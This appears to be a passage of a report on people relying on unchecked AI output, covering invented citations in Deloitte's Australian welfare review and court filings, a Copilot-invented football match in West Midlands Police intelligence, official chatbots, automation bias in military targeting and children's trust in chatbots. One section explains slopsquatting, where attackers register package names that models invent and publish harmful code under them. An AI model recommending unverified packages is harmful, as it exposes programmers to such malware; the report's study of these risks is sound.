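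Bad advice on pensions and investments can take years to discover, even when regulators are looking for it. The firm that the FCA fined £897,840 had advised members of British Steel's pension scheme, many of whom transferred out around 2017. Investments can also lose money when the advice was sound, which makes bad advice harder to identify. A 30-year-old who picks an unsuitable pension fund on a chatbot's recommendation today may not discover the mistake until the 2050s, and will probably no longer have a record of the conversation.

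## Government and courts: invented sources in official documents

Unlike someone reading a chatbot's reply, a minister reading a consultant's report or a judge reading a lawyer's argument may not know that AI wrote part of it. Both have good reason to think a professional checked the document, because consultants and lawyers normally check their work. Their belief is therefore usually sounder than a chatbot user's, though it can still be wrong about a particular footnote.

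Extra readers help only if they check the references themselves. Three people who independently looked up every reference and each caught 80 per cent of the fakes would together miss only one fake in 125. But if each assumes that one of the others has looked, every fake stays in a document that all three have approved.

### How invented sources got into an Australian report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte is the consulting firm whose UK arm ran the polls on AI accuracy. Emails and letters the government later released show where the errors in the review came from and who missed them.

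Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September 2025 to the Department of Finance. DEWR had assessed and approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code, but the false references came from a different use of AI. At the end of the review, Deloitte's team gave AI tools its source list and draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations following a style guide. It also had AI shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte called these "publishing related tasks", and the team may have thought they needed less care than the analysis. But a language model completes a citation by writing what is likely to come next, so it can invent a title that still fits the style guide.

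Deloitte's own reviewers had the first chance to catch the errors. A February 2025 progress report released by DEWR shows a draft going through internal review, months before the team finished the citations. The firm had trained its staff to check AI output against the sources. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that staff reviewed the output, correcting some errors and missing others. In its chief executive's apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Probably nobody looked up every reference, since anyone who searched for one of the invented books would not have found it.

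DEWR had the next chance to catch the invented sources. The second footnote of an earlier document in the same review, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, cited a book that did not exist. On 1 July an official emailed Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" in the final report, most of them broken links in footnotes, according to correspondence released by DEWR. The official had evidently tried the links, but the invented books and articles had none, so this check could not catch them. Under the timetable, DEWR had until the end of 2 July to give feedback, and Deloitte delivered the report on 4 July.

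Someone could have looked up all of the report's roughly 140 footnotes in about 12 hours, at five minutes each, which would have cost little compared with the A$440,000 fee. DEWR presumably thought it had paid for that work. In a letter that DEWR released, its deputy secretary later told Deloitte that the department had "expected the highest level of quality assurance".

Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who caught the errors, had no duty to check for them. He found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues, Cyber Daily reports. A reader from another field would probably have accepted them. On 22 August a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* raised the problem with DEWR and Deloitte. The Department of Finance, which oversees government contracts, admitted to senators that it had learned of the errors from the press, according to the Greens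 (2025).

Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation in the report's account of a court case on unlawful welfare debts. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs, and had misspelt the judge's name. Karp (2025) reports in *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* that DEWR staff checked each reference and found 59 potential errors. These included wrong dates and misspelt names, so fewer than 59 were inventions.

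Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the fee. The partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, and officials believed that the firm had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a copy of a newspaper article. In February 2026, a further corrected version of the report replaced Deloitte's corrected version published in October 2025, according to the notice on DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

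### Other governments

Journalists found similar errors in at least three other government documents in 2025:

| Document | Invented sources found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador's education plan | At least 15 | The province acknowledged a small number of potential errors |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's health workforce plan, by Deloitte | At least 4 | Deloitte stood by its recommendations |
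| The US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health | At least 7 | The White House blamed "formatting issues" |

One source in the Canadian education plan was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, which does not exist. A university's citation style guide uses the same reference as a made-up example. The health workforce plan cost the province about C$1.6 million. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies in that plan that carried the names of real researchers. Real names make a fake study more convincing to most readers, but the researchers named will know at once that something is wrong. An epidemiologist named in the American report confirmed that she had not written the paper it credited to her.

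Outsiders found the errors in all of these documents. Officials may catch other invented sources and delete them from drafts, but newspapers don't report those cases, so the published ones show that official review can fail, but not how often it does.

The problem continued in 2026. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments, including South Africa's. In the United States, a federal judge found that the health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations, according to *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (Crosscheck, 2026).

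### Whether the findings stand

Deloitte and the White House both said that the false references did not affect the substance of their reports. A DEWR spokesman also said that the recommendations in Deloitte's report had not changed (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

For the Australian report, this defence is partly right. Deloitte's main task was to compare a computer system with the law and policy it was meant to apply, and a fault in the code is still a fault even if the report cites an invented law book. A separate investigation also found common themes with Deloitte's review, including poor alignment with the legislation, according to a briefing released by DEWR. Rudge went too far in arguing that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI on the code, and other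 evidence supports Deloitte's findings.

The defence is weaker for the report's legal and academic arguments, because of how Deloitte replaced the nonexistent sources. It had cited a nonexistent book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford in six places, with various page numbers. It proposed to replace all six citations with the same chapter of a different book, without page numbers. It also offered to replace a nonexistent article on lessons from the social security system with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If Deloitte had drawn these points from particular sources, it should have been able to name them. Rudge criticised the replacements on similar grounds in *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*.

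A false reference did not always mean that a claim was unsupported. Deloitte cited an article by Terry Carney, a welfare law academic, under the wrong title, but the article did exist in the journal issue cited. The AI may have garbled a source that the team had used.

Deloitte's corrected report disclosed the AI tool that DEWR had approved for analysing code. Readers also needed to know which tools had produced the false citations, but Deloitte's letter listing the changes mentions no disclosure of those tools.

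The defence that invented references don't affect a document's substance fails when the law requires evidence for a decision, because the references are then part of the substance. Crosscheck points out that the invented citations in the teenage pregnancy policy appeared exactly where the law required evidence. Real sources can also fail to support a claim. The "Make America Healthy Again" report cited a study to support a point about children's sleep, but the researcher said the study had involved college students.

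American judges have rejected the same defence from lawyers. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up rather than a correction, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in place.

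A party can still be right when its citations are false. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the researcher Damien Charlotin says some lawyers have won despite citing invented cases because they had the better argument. But in those cases a judge examined the argument without the invented support. When Deloitte first assured DEWR that the findings stood, nobody had examined them that way.

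### Why courts catch errors that ministries miss

In a lawsuit, the other side gains if a citation turns out to be false. Citations are also easy to check, because reported cases have standard references that a lawyer can look up in a database within minutes. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023. The tax authority's officials caught Marc Gunnarsson's invented tribunal decisions in the same way.

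A ministry that commissions a report has no such opponent. Its officials want the report finished, and outside groups that like the conclusions have little reason to search the footnotes for mistakes. ACOSS, an Australian welfare organisation, for example, cited Deloitte's report as clear evidence of flaws across the whole penalty system, and it may well have been right about the system.

The leading English ruling covers two cases that the High Court heard together in 2025. In *Ayinde*, the barrister for a homeless man bringing a claim against the London borough of Haringey cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers could not find them and asked for copies, the claimant's side dismissed the problem as minor citation errors, much as DEWR had listed broken footnotes under formatting.

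In the other case, a man was suing a bank for about £89 million, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited on his behalf did not exist. His solicitor had taken on trust legal research that the client had done with AI, though the client could reasonably expect the solicitor to check it. The court found this extraordinary and referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

A lawyer in the United States came even closer to the belief in the first premise. Her firm represented the insurer State Farm, and eight of the firm's court filings cited nonexistent authorities. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, reports that she wrongly thought her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw legal database and ran its own check on citations. She had an obvious motive to tell the court this, but the mistake is plausible because some legal products do check citations. Her belief was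 about one step in a specific product, so telling her that the step did not exist would probably have changed what she did.

### How many invented citations reach the courts

Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few where the use of AI was only alleged. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Vaquill had analysed the entries six weeks earlier:

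| Group | Cases on 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide | 2,184 |
| United States | 1,492 |
| US cases involving people representing themselves | 885 |
| US cases involving lawyers | 587 |

People without lawyers account for 59 per cent of the American cases. They often can't afford a lawyer and may not know how to look up a judgment. Lawyers have fewer excuses, but the number of American cases involving them rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

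The number of cases logged each quarter has recently begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. His count for the fourth was still incomplete in late November, when it stood at 117. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and says "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

British figures are much smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected or confirmed cases by October. Journalists who searched published judgments from England and Wales found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). One was a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, in which a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling.

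Public prosecutors have made the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, she may not have meant to use a chatbot.

These counts include only what somebody noticed. Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the true rate by searching millions of American legal filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid citations. They found no spike after chatbots appeared, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they give is that people also make citation errors, so ordinary typing mistakes may hide the invented citations. The result suggests that AI had not flooded the courts with false citations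 through 2025, but a few thousand could easily go undetected among so many filings.

When neither side has a lawyer, an opponent is less likely to catch an invented case. The judge may then be the only person who can tell that the case is invented, and judges can miss it.

### Errors in judges' own orders

In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, as American judges often allow the winning side to do. The wife appealed, arguing that the fake cases made the order void, and the appeals court set it aside in June 2025. Until she objected, anyone who read the order would reasonably have assumed that the judge had looked up the cases.

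The following month, two federal judges withdrew orders containing serious errors. Julien Neals's ruling in a New Jersey shareholder lawsuit contained invented quotations and misdescribed cases. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law in dispute. Lawyers in both cases pointed out the mistakes.

Both judges told the Senate in October 2025 what had happened. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT although his chambers prohibited it. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft his order. Each said the court had released a draft before it went through the usual review in his chambers. The parties caught the errors quickly because the orders affected them and they knew the case. A misstatement of the law that harmed neither side might have gone uncorrected, and lawyers could have cited it as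 genuine in later cases.

### Official chatbots

People have particular reason to trust a chatbot on a government website, since governments normally check the guidance they publish. In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation, found that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal. The chatbot drew its information from web pages the city had approved, but nobody read its replies before they went to business owners.

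The city kept the chatbot running and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that the city would scrap it, partly to save money. No one knows how many businesses followed the chatbot's advice. An employer who did would have broken the law while believing that the city had approved the practice, and might have learned of the mistake only when a worker complained.

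The UK government found signs of this misplaced trust when it tested a chatbot for its official website, GOV.UK, before releasing one widely. Its Government Digital Service reported in 2024 that most users found the answers useful, but the answers were less accurate than the service wanted. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. This finding comes closer than most poll results to showing that people believe the answers have been checked, because these users were relying on a publisher that does check its ordinary pages.

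### Rules on human review, and whether they work

Many public servants use AI, and surveys suggest that they often trust it. In a 2024 study, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 British professionals in health, education, social work and the emergency services. They found that 22 per cent actively used generative AI and 61 per cent trusted its output, but only 32 per cent felt that their workplace had clear guidance on it. Most respondents were front-line workers, so the figures may not apply to officials who write reports.

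In a UK business department's evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024, 22 per cent of the staff who answered the survey had identified hallucinations and 43 per cent had not. Some of the 43 per cent may have received accurate answers, while others may not have looked closely enough to find the mistakes. Neither result shows how often officials look up a source before they pass a document on.

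Governments and courts have responded mainly by telling people to check AI output. British government guidance calls for meaningful human control over AI. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, advises users to verify AI-generated content independently. One American state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Vaquill reports that the federal appeal court for Texas and neighbouring states considered a rule on certifying AI use but decided against it.

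There is little evidence that such rules work. Deloitte had trained its staff to compare AI output with the sources, and Neals had banned AI from legal research, yet the errors got through. The High Court said in *Ayinde* that guidance alone was not enough. But these are all failures, and nobody hears about it when a rule leads someone to remove an invented case before filing. Charlotin's figures have fallen, but better models could explain that. Researchers could compare the rate of false citations in courts before and after they adopt a rule, and in similar courts without one.

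A rule seems more likely to work if it requires evidence of the check, because anyone can sign a statement that the citations are accurate without looking at them. Wingate now requires his staff to print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the draft, which they can't do if the case does not exist. The source of the printout matters because a chatbot can also invent the text of a case. When the court in *Mata v. Avianca* asked about the invented cases, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had written.

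Ministries could require something similar. After the scandal, DEWR's staff made a table listing each reference with a verdict and usually a link to its source. If Deloitte had been required to supply that table with its report, it would have discovered the missing works before DEWR did. The staff marked one academic article as accurate in one footnote and in need of review in another, but even an imperfect check of every reference would have caught most of the inventions.

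Software can now do part of this work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American charity, that compare citations with real court records. These tools can quickly show that a case doesn't exist, but it is harder to establish that a real case supports the argument. Hicks warns that AI's mistakes also include arguments that quietly hurt the client. A person has to read the case to find such errors. As models invent fewer sources, these errors will make up more of those that remain, and a reader who sees that every citation is real may conclude too easily that someone has checked the argument.

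## Security: policing, software and military decisions

Officials can often correct an invented footnote before anyone acts on the report, but there may be less time to catch errors in policing, software and military decisions. West Midlands Police had seven weeks to discover that a football match in its planning documents had never happened. A programmer can install harmful software seconds after a chatbot suggests it, and an air-defence crew may have about a minute to decide whether to fire.

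### An invented football match in police intelligence

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting supporters. Three weeks earlier, on the advice of West Midlands Police, Birmingham's safety advisory group had decided to give them no tickets. The group includes the council, the police and others, and advises on the risks of events. The prime minister called the ban wrong, and the group agreed to reconsider it on 24 October.

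The police wrote in their report for that meeting that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, and a check of West Ham's results would have shown this.

Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, later wrote to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the match got into the report after the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot on 5 September to research Maccabi's last visit to the UK (Guildford, 2026). The manager emailed the results that day to the silver commander, who was responsible for the tactical plan and noted them in it. On 17 September the manager presented them at a meeting of the operation's commanders. Anyone who handled the claim could have looked the match up in a minute or two, but the silver commander still included it in the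 report in October.

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that could have tested the claim. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, who inspects police forces, examined what happened in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). He found that some of the report's material never went through that structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The advisory group didn't catch the error either. Its chair had asked for information robust enough to rely on, and its members had much the same reason to trust a police report as a minister has to trust a consultant's.

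### What the officers believed

On 1 December, Guildford told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said "We do not use AI" and, JOE reports, explained that football officers had found nothing relevant in their usual database of past matches and had "basically Googled" it. The committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function. He replied that he had been told it was just a Google search, but three days later he learned that Copilot had been used.

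The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that Guildford did not mislead MPs on purpose, but criticises his lack of curiosity. He was wrong about the information's source, which is different from wrongly believing someone had checked it. An ordinary search result would have needed checking too. If his account of the database is right, the officers also had a warning, because the database had no record of the match, which never happened.

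The published documents don't show whether the silver commander knew that the information came from Copilot, or what he thought the intelligence manager had done to check it. The commander had some reason to assume that information emailed by an intelligence manager had been checked. The case is therefore good evidence that officers relied on an unchecked answer, but much weaker evidence that they did so because they thought Copilot's answers had been checked.

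### How much the AI errors contributed to the ban

The invented match probably did not cause the ban. The group decided on 16 October, before it had the written report. Cooke reviewed recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found that they did not include the match or most of the other errors in the report, although commanders would have had those errors in mind when they made their recommendation.

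The stronger case against Copilot concerns the serious disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax in November 2024. The committee calls the force's assessment of that disorder the "tipping point" for the ban. It saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. A letter that the police sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban, also contained material from an AI search.

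The police report made several claims about Amsterdam that were badly wrong. It described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into the river, but Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. It also described serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers, while the official Dutch reports mention an assault on only one driver.

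The published evidence doesn't separate Copilot's mistakes from the officers' own. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police told inspectors they had deployed 1,200, and the 5,000 were in Paris for a different match. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, meaning that officers gave too much weight to information that fitted their expectations. They might well have exaggerated the disorder without AI.

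The force also had intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visiting fans, so the group might have banned the fans even if every statement in the police documents had been true. The force's new leadership has acknowledged that the ban seriously damaged relations with Birmingham's Jewish community, but nobody can say how much of that damage Copilot caused.

### What followed in the West Midlands

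Guildford retired on 16 January 2026. According to The JC, his temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended Copilot across the force until it had clear rules for using AI. Staff had apparently used Copilot without permission. An MP told the Commons in February that the force had been considering AI but had not yet authorised it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary records.

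In August the police watchdog notified Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The notices don't necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow (IOPC, 2026).

The inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommends that chief constables put robust checks around intelligence that AI helped to produce, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare their use of AI and have a person verify the results. These recommendations would address the invented match, but they would not have caught the assumption about 5,000 officers, which needed checking just as much.

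### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Sometimes a person checks a machine's output correctly, but whoever acts on the output doesn't learn the result. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. The county's schools use Omnilert, an image-detection system that searches security camera footage for guns. It flagged a 16-year-old pupil who had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. Omnilert isn't a chatbot, so the case isn't evidence of how often language models are wrong.

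Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department official reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station |
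| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrived |

The boy told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only a crisp packet.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how the principal had missed the cancellation. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, and anyone doing this on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

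Omnilert's software was clearly wrong, and the error clearly harmed the boy, who is now in therapy and avoids the benches where police stopped him. It is less clear whether the principal relied too much on the software. The principal looked at the image and tried to contact safety staff before calling the police. Fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required the police, which was a good reason to wait for the reviewers, but waiting could have been fatal if the gun had been real.

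The system sent the alert to the principal and the reviewers at the same time, so the principal received it before the reviewers had checked it. If the system had sent the principal only alerts that the reviewers had confirmed, real alerts would have arrived about two minutes later, but the principal would never have received this one. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts.

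### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish in public registries. Installing one usually takes a single typed command, and its code can then run with the programmer's access to files and passwords. A language model that writes code also names the packages the code needs. It produces these names the same way Deloitte's tools produced book titles, so some names sound right but refer to packages that don't exist.

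Usually this does little harm, because the registry has no package of that name and the installation fails with an error message. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and publish harmful code under it. The installation then succeeds, so no error message warns the programmer. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*.

The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented names. When they repeated a sample of the prompts ten times each, 43 per cent of the invented names came up every time, so repeating a question is a poor way to expose an invented package.

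*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured the problem again with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some small enough to run on a laptop. The shares of package names that were invented are:

| Study | Models | Invented |
|---|---|---|
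| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial models from 2024 | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open models from 2024 | 21.7% |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Five leading models from 2026 | 3.63% to 5.02% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, Python code | 24.7% |

The leading models of 2026 were about as likely to invent a software package as the best commercial models of 2024, although they are far better at most other things. Within each family, larger models invented packages less often. For example, the rate was 47.9 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and 27.6 per cent for the larger one.

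These rates depend heavily on how researchers count and what they ask. In the test of eight models, the Python figure would have been 32.3 per cent if the researchers had wrongly counted parts of Python's built-in library as invented packages. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that small models invented more names when prompts were designed to trick them. A programmer who asks for help with a routine task probably gets fewer invented names than the table suggests.

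*Names Can Hurt* found that about half of the package names invented by the small models it tested already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages in Python's main registry. Confirming that a package exists therefore shows only that somebody registered the name. It is safer to check who publishes the package and whether the project's official documentation recommends it.

People install software packages whose names chatbots have invented. In late 2023 Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, published an empty package under a name that chatbots had repeatedly made up. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems probably made many of them, but the Chinese company Alibaba had copied the installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects. The experiment shows that people relied on the invented name, but the package was harmless, so it doesn't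 show that anyone was hurt.

There is less evidence of actual attacks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that at least 23 of the package names that models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed. Attackers may have chosen those names for other reasons, such as their similarity to popular packages, and the finding doesn't show that anyone installed the malware on a chatbot's advice. Even so, all five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five.

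### Whether programmers review AI-written code

Many programmers do not always check AI-written code, even though they do not fully trust it. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96 per cent said they did not fully trust such code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project's recorded history). Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from these findings. The other 52 per cent may check most of the time, and colleagues or automated tests may examine the code later.

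Some developers skip checks because checking is hard work. In the same survey, 38 per cent said that reviewing AI-written code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's. A colleague can explain why they wrote a line the way they did, and while an AI can also produce an explanation, the reviewer has to judge whether it is right.

AI-written code often has flaws that a review could catch. In 2025 Veracode, another company that sells code-checking tools, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, and 45 per cent of the results contained a known type of security weakness. A 2026 update found little overall improvement. Veracode chose tasks in which such weaknesses were likely and didn't give the same tasks to human programmers, so its figure doesn't show how often everyday AI code is insecure or whether people would do better.

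Automated tests catch only some of the problems in AI-written code. In March 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes they reviewed that had passed a benchmark's tests. Some had poor style, but others didn't work properly or broke other code. The AI systems that wrote the changes dated from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are better. The older systems also had no chance to revise their work after the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer would.

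Perry and colleagues (2023), at Stanford, ran the best-known experiment on overreliance in programming, though it is now old. They gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer flaws. This supports the idea that misplaced confidence leads people to accept bad output, although participants could have had that confidence without thinking anyone had checked the code.

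A flaw harms someone only if it reaches software that people use and then causes a failure or lets an attacker in. Most of these studies don't follow the code that far. They show that unchecked AI code is often faulty and that many developers don't always check the code they get from AI, but they don't measure how many break-ins result.

### Automation bias in national security

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on automation bias in security decisions. The participants were 9,000 members of the public in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK. They judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, saw a suggestion supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers.

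How much people relied on the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

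A short training course on AI could therefore make a sceptical officer rely on it too much. But the experiment compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and didn't teach them anything about it, so it can't show that a course would have this effect. The participants were also civilians with no lives at stake, and the AI was an aid for identifying aircraft rather than a chatbot.

People were also more willing to follow an aid, whether human or AI, when the researchers described it as highly competent, much as a regulator's approval reassured the heart-monitor patients.

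Older military systems show how serious overreliance can be. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The software was not a language model, and other faults contributed, including a failure in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

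A person can also approve an AI's answer too quickly to check it properly. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army disputes this account and says its analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, they were not acting on a mistaken belief that the names had already been checked, because they knew the error rate and were responsible for the checking themselves.

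### Language models in defence

Armed forces now use language models too. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that US Marines in the Pacific had used them to summarise foreign news and help write intelligence reports. One officer said they still had to validate the sources. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon said in its announcement that grounding Gemini in Google Search would make the output reliable and greatly reduce hallucinations. A reader could easily take this to mean that each answer has been checked.

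In March 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Anthropic's Claude, used within a military system called Maven, had helped to suggest and rank targets for American strikes on Iran. The American commander in the region said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That promise leaves open how long people spend on each target and whether they look at evidence other than the AI's.

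The main American policy leaves that open as well. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. It also covers weapons, whereas a language model that ranks targets for an analyst is only advisory, even if the analyst nearly always follows its ranking.

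Some intelligence now reaches its readers without any human review. In June 2025 Frank Whitworth, then director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said the agency had begun to circulate AI-generated products with no human involvement. It uses a standard template to mark them as AI-generated. Readers can tell from the label that nobody has checked the product, but the label may be lost when someone copies a sentence into a briefing, as happened with Copilot's football match.

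There seems to be no well-documented public case in which a language model's false statement led to a death in a military operation. Such a case could easily stay secret, because outsiders rarely see classified target lists. The errors in the West Midlands report, by contrast, came to light partly because the *Sunday Times* obtained a copy and asked the Dutch police about it.

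## Education: pupils, teachers and the accusation of cheating

Judges and intelligence officers know how to test a source, even if they sometimes don't. A 12-year-old who asks a chatbot about photosynthesis is still learning both the subject and how to judge what she reads.

### What children believe

The polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,018 UK children aged 8 to 17 in November 2025 for the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026). Nominet, which runs the .UK internet registry, paid for the survey, and its *Awareness, Transparency, and Trust* reports that 31 per cent agreed that they believe everything AI tells them, 43 per cent disagreed and 23 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. The 31 per cent is close to the share of adult UK users who told Deloitte in 2024 that AI is always accurate. It probably also includes many children who meant "nearly everything".

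Of the children, 54 per cent said they often check whether what AI tells them is correct, but only 17 per cent said they had seen it give false information. So at least 37 per cent say they often check but haven't seen an error. By comparison, 81 per cent of American adult users said a chatbot had given them false information within the past month, so many of the children probably check less often than they say, or in ways that don't catch mistakes. Others may ask only easy questions, or mostly use voice assistants such as Alexa, which the survey counted as AI.

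A survey of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 for Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that 64 per cent had used a chatbot. Of these, 51 per cent were confident that its advice was true, 40 per cent had no concerns about following it, and 36 per cent weren't sure whether to be concerned. One 14-year-old boy knew that chatbots make mistakes but said "it doesn't change how I interact with it too much".

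Among vulnerable children, meaning those with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help, 50 per cent of chatbot users had no concerns about following the chatbots' advice. Only about 130 such children answered, but chance alone would not easily explain the gap. Nearly a quarter of them said they use chatbots because they have nobody else to speak to, so there may be no adult to question any bad advice they get.

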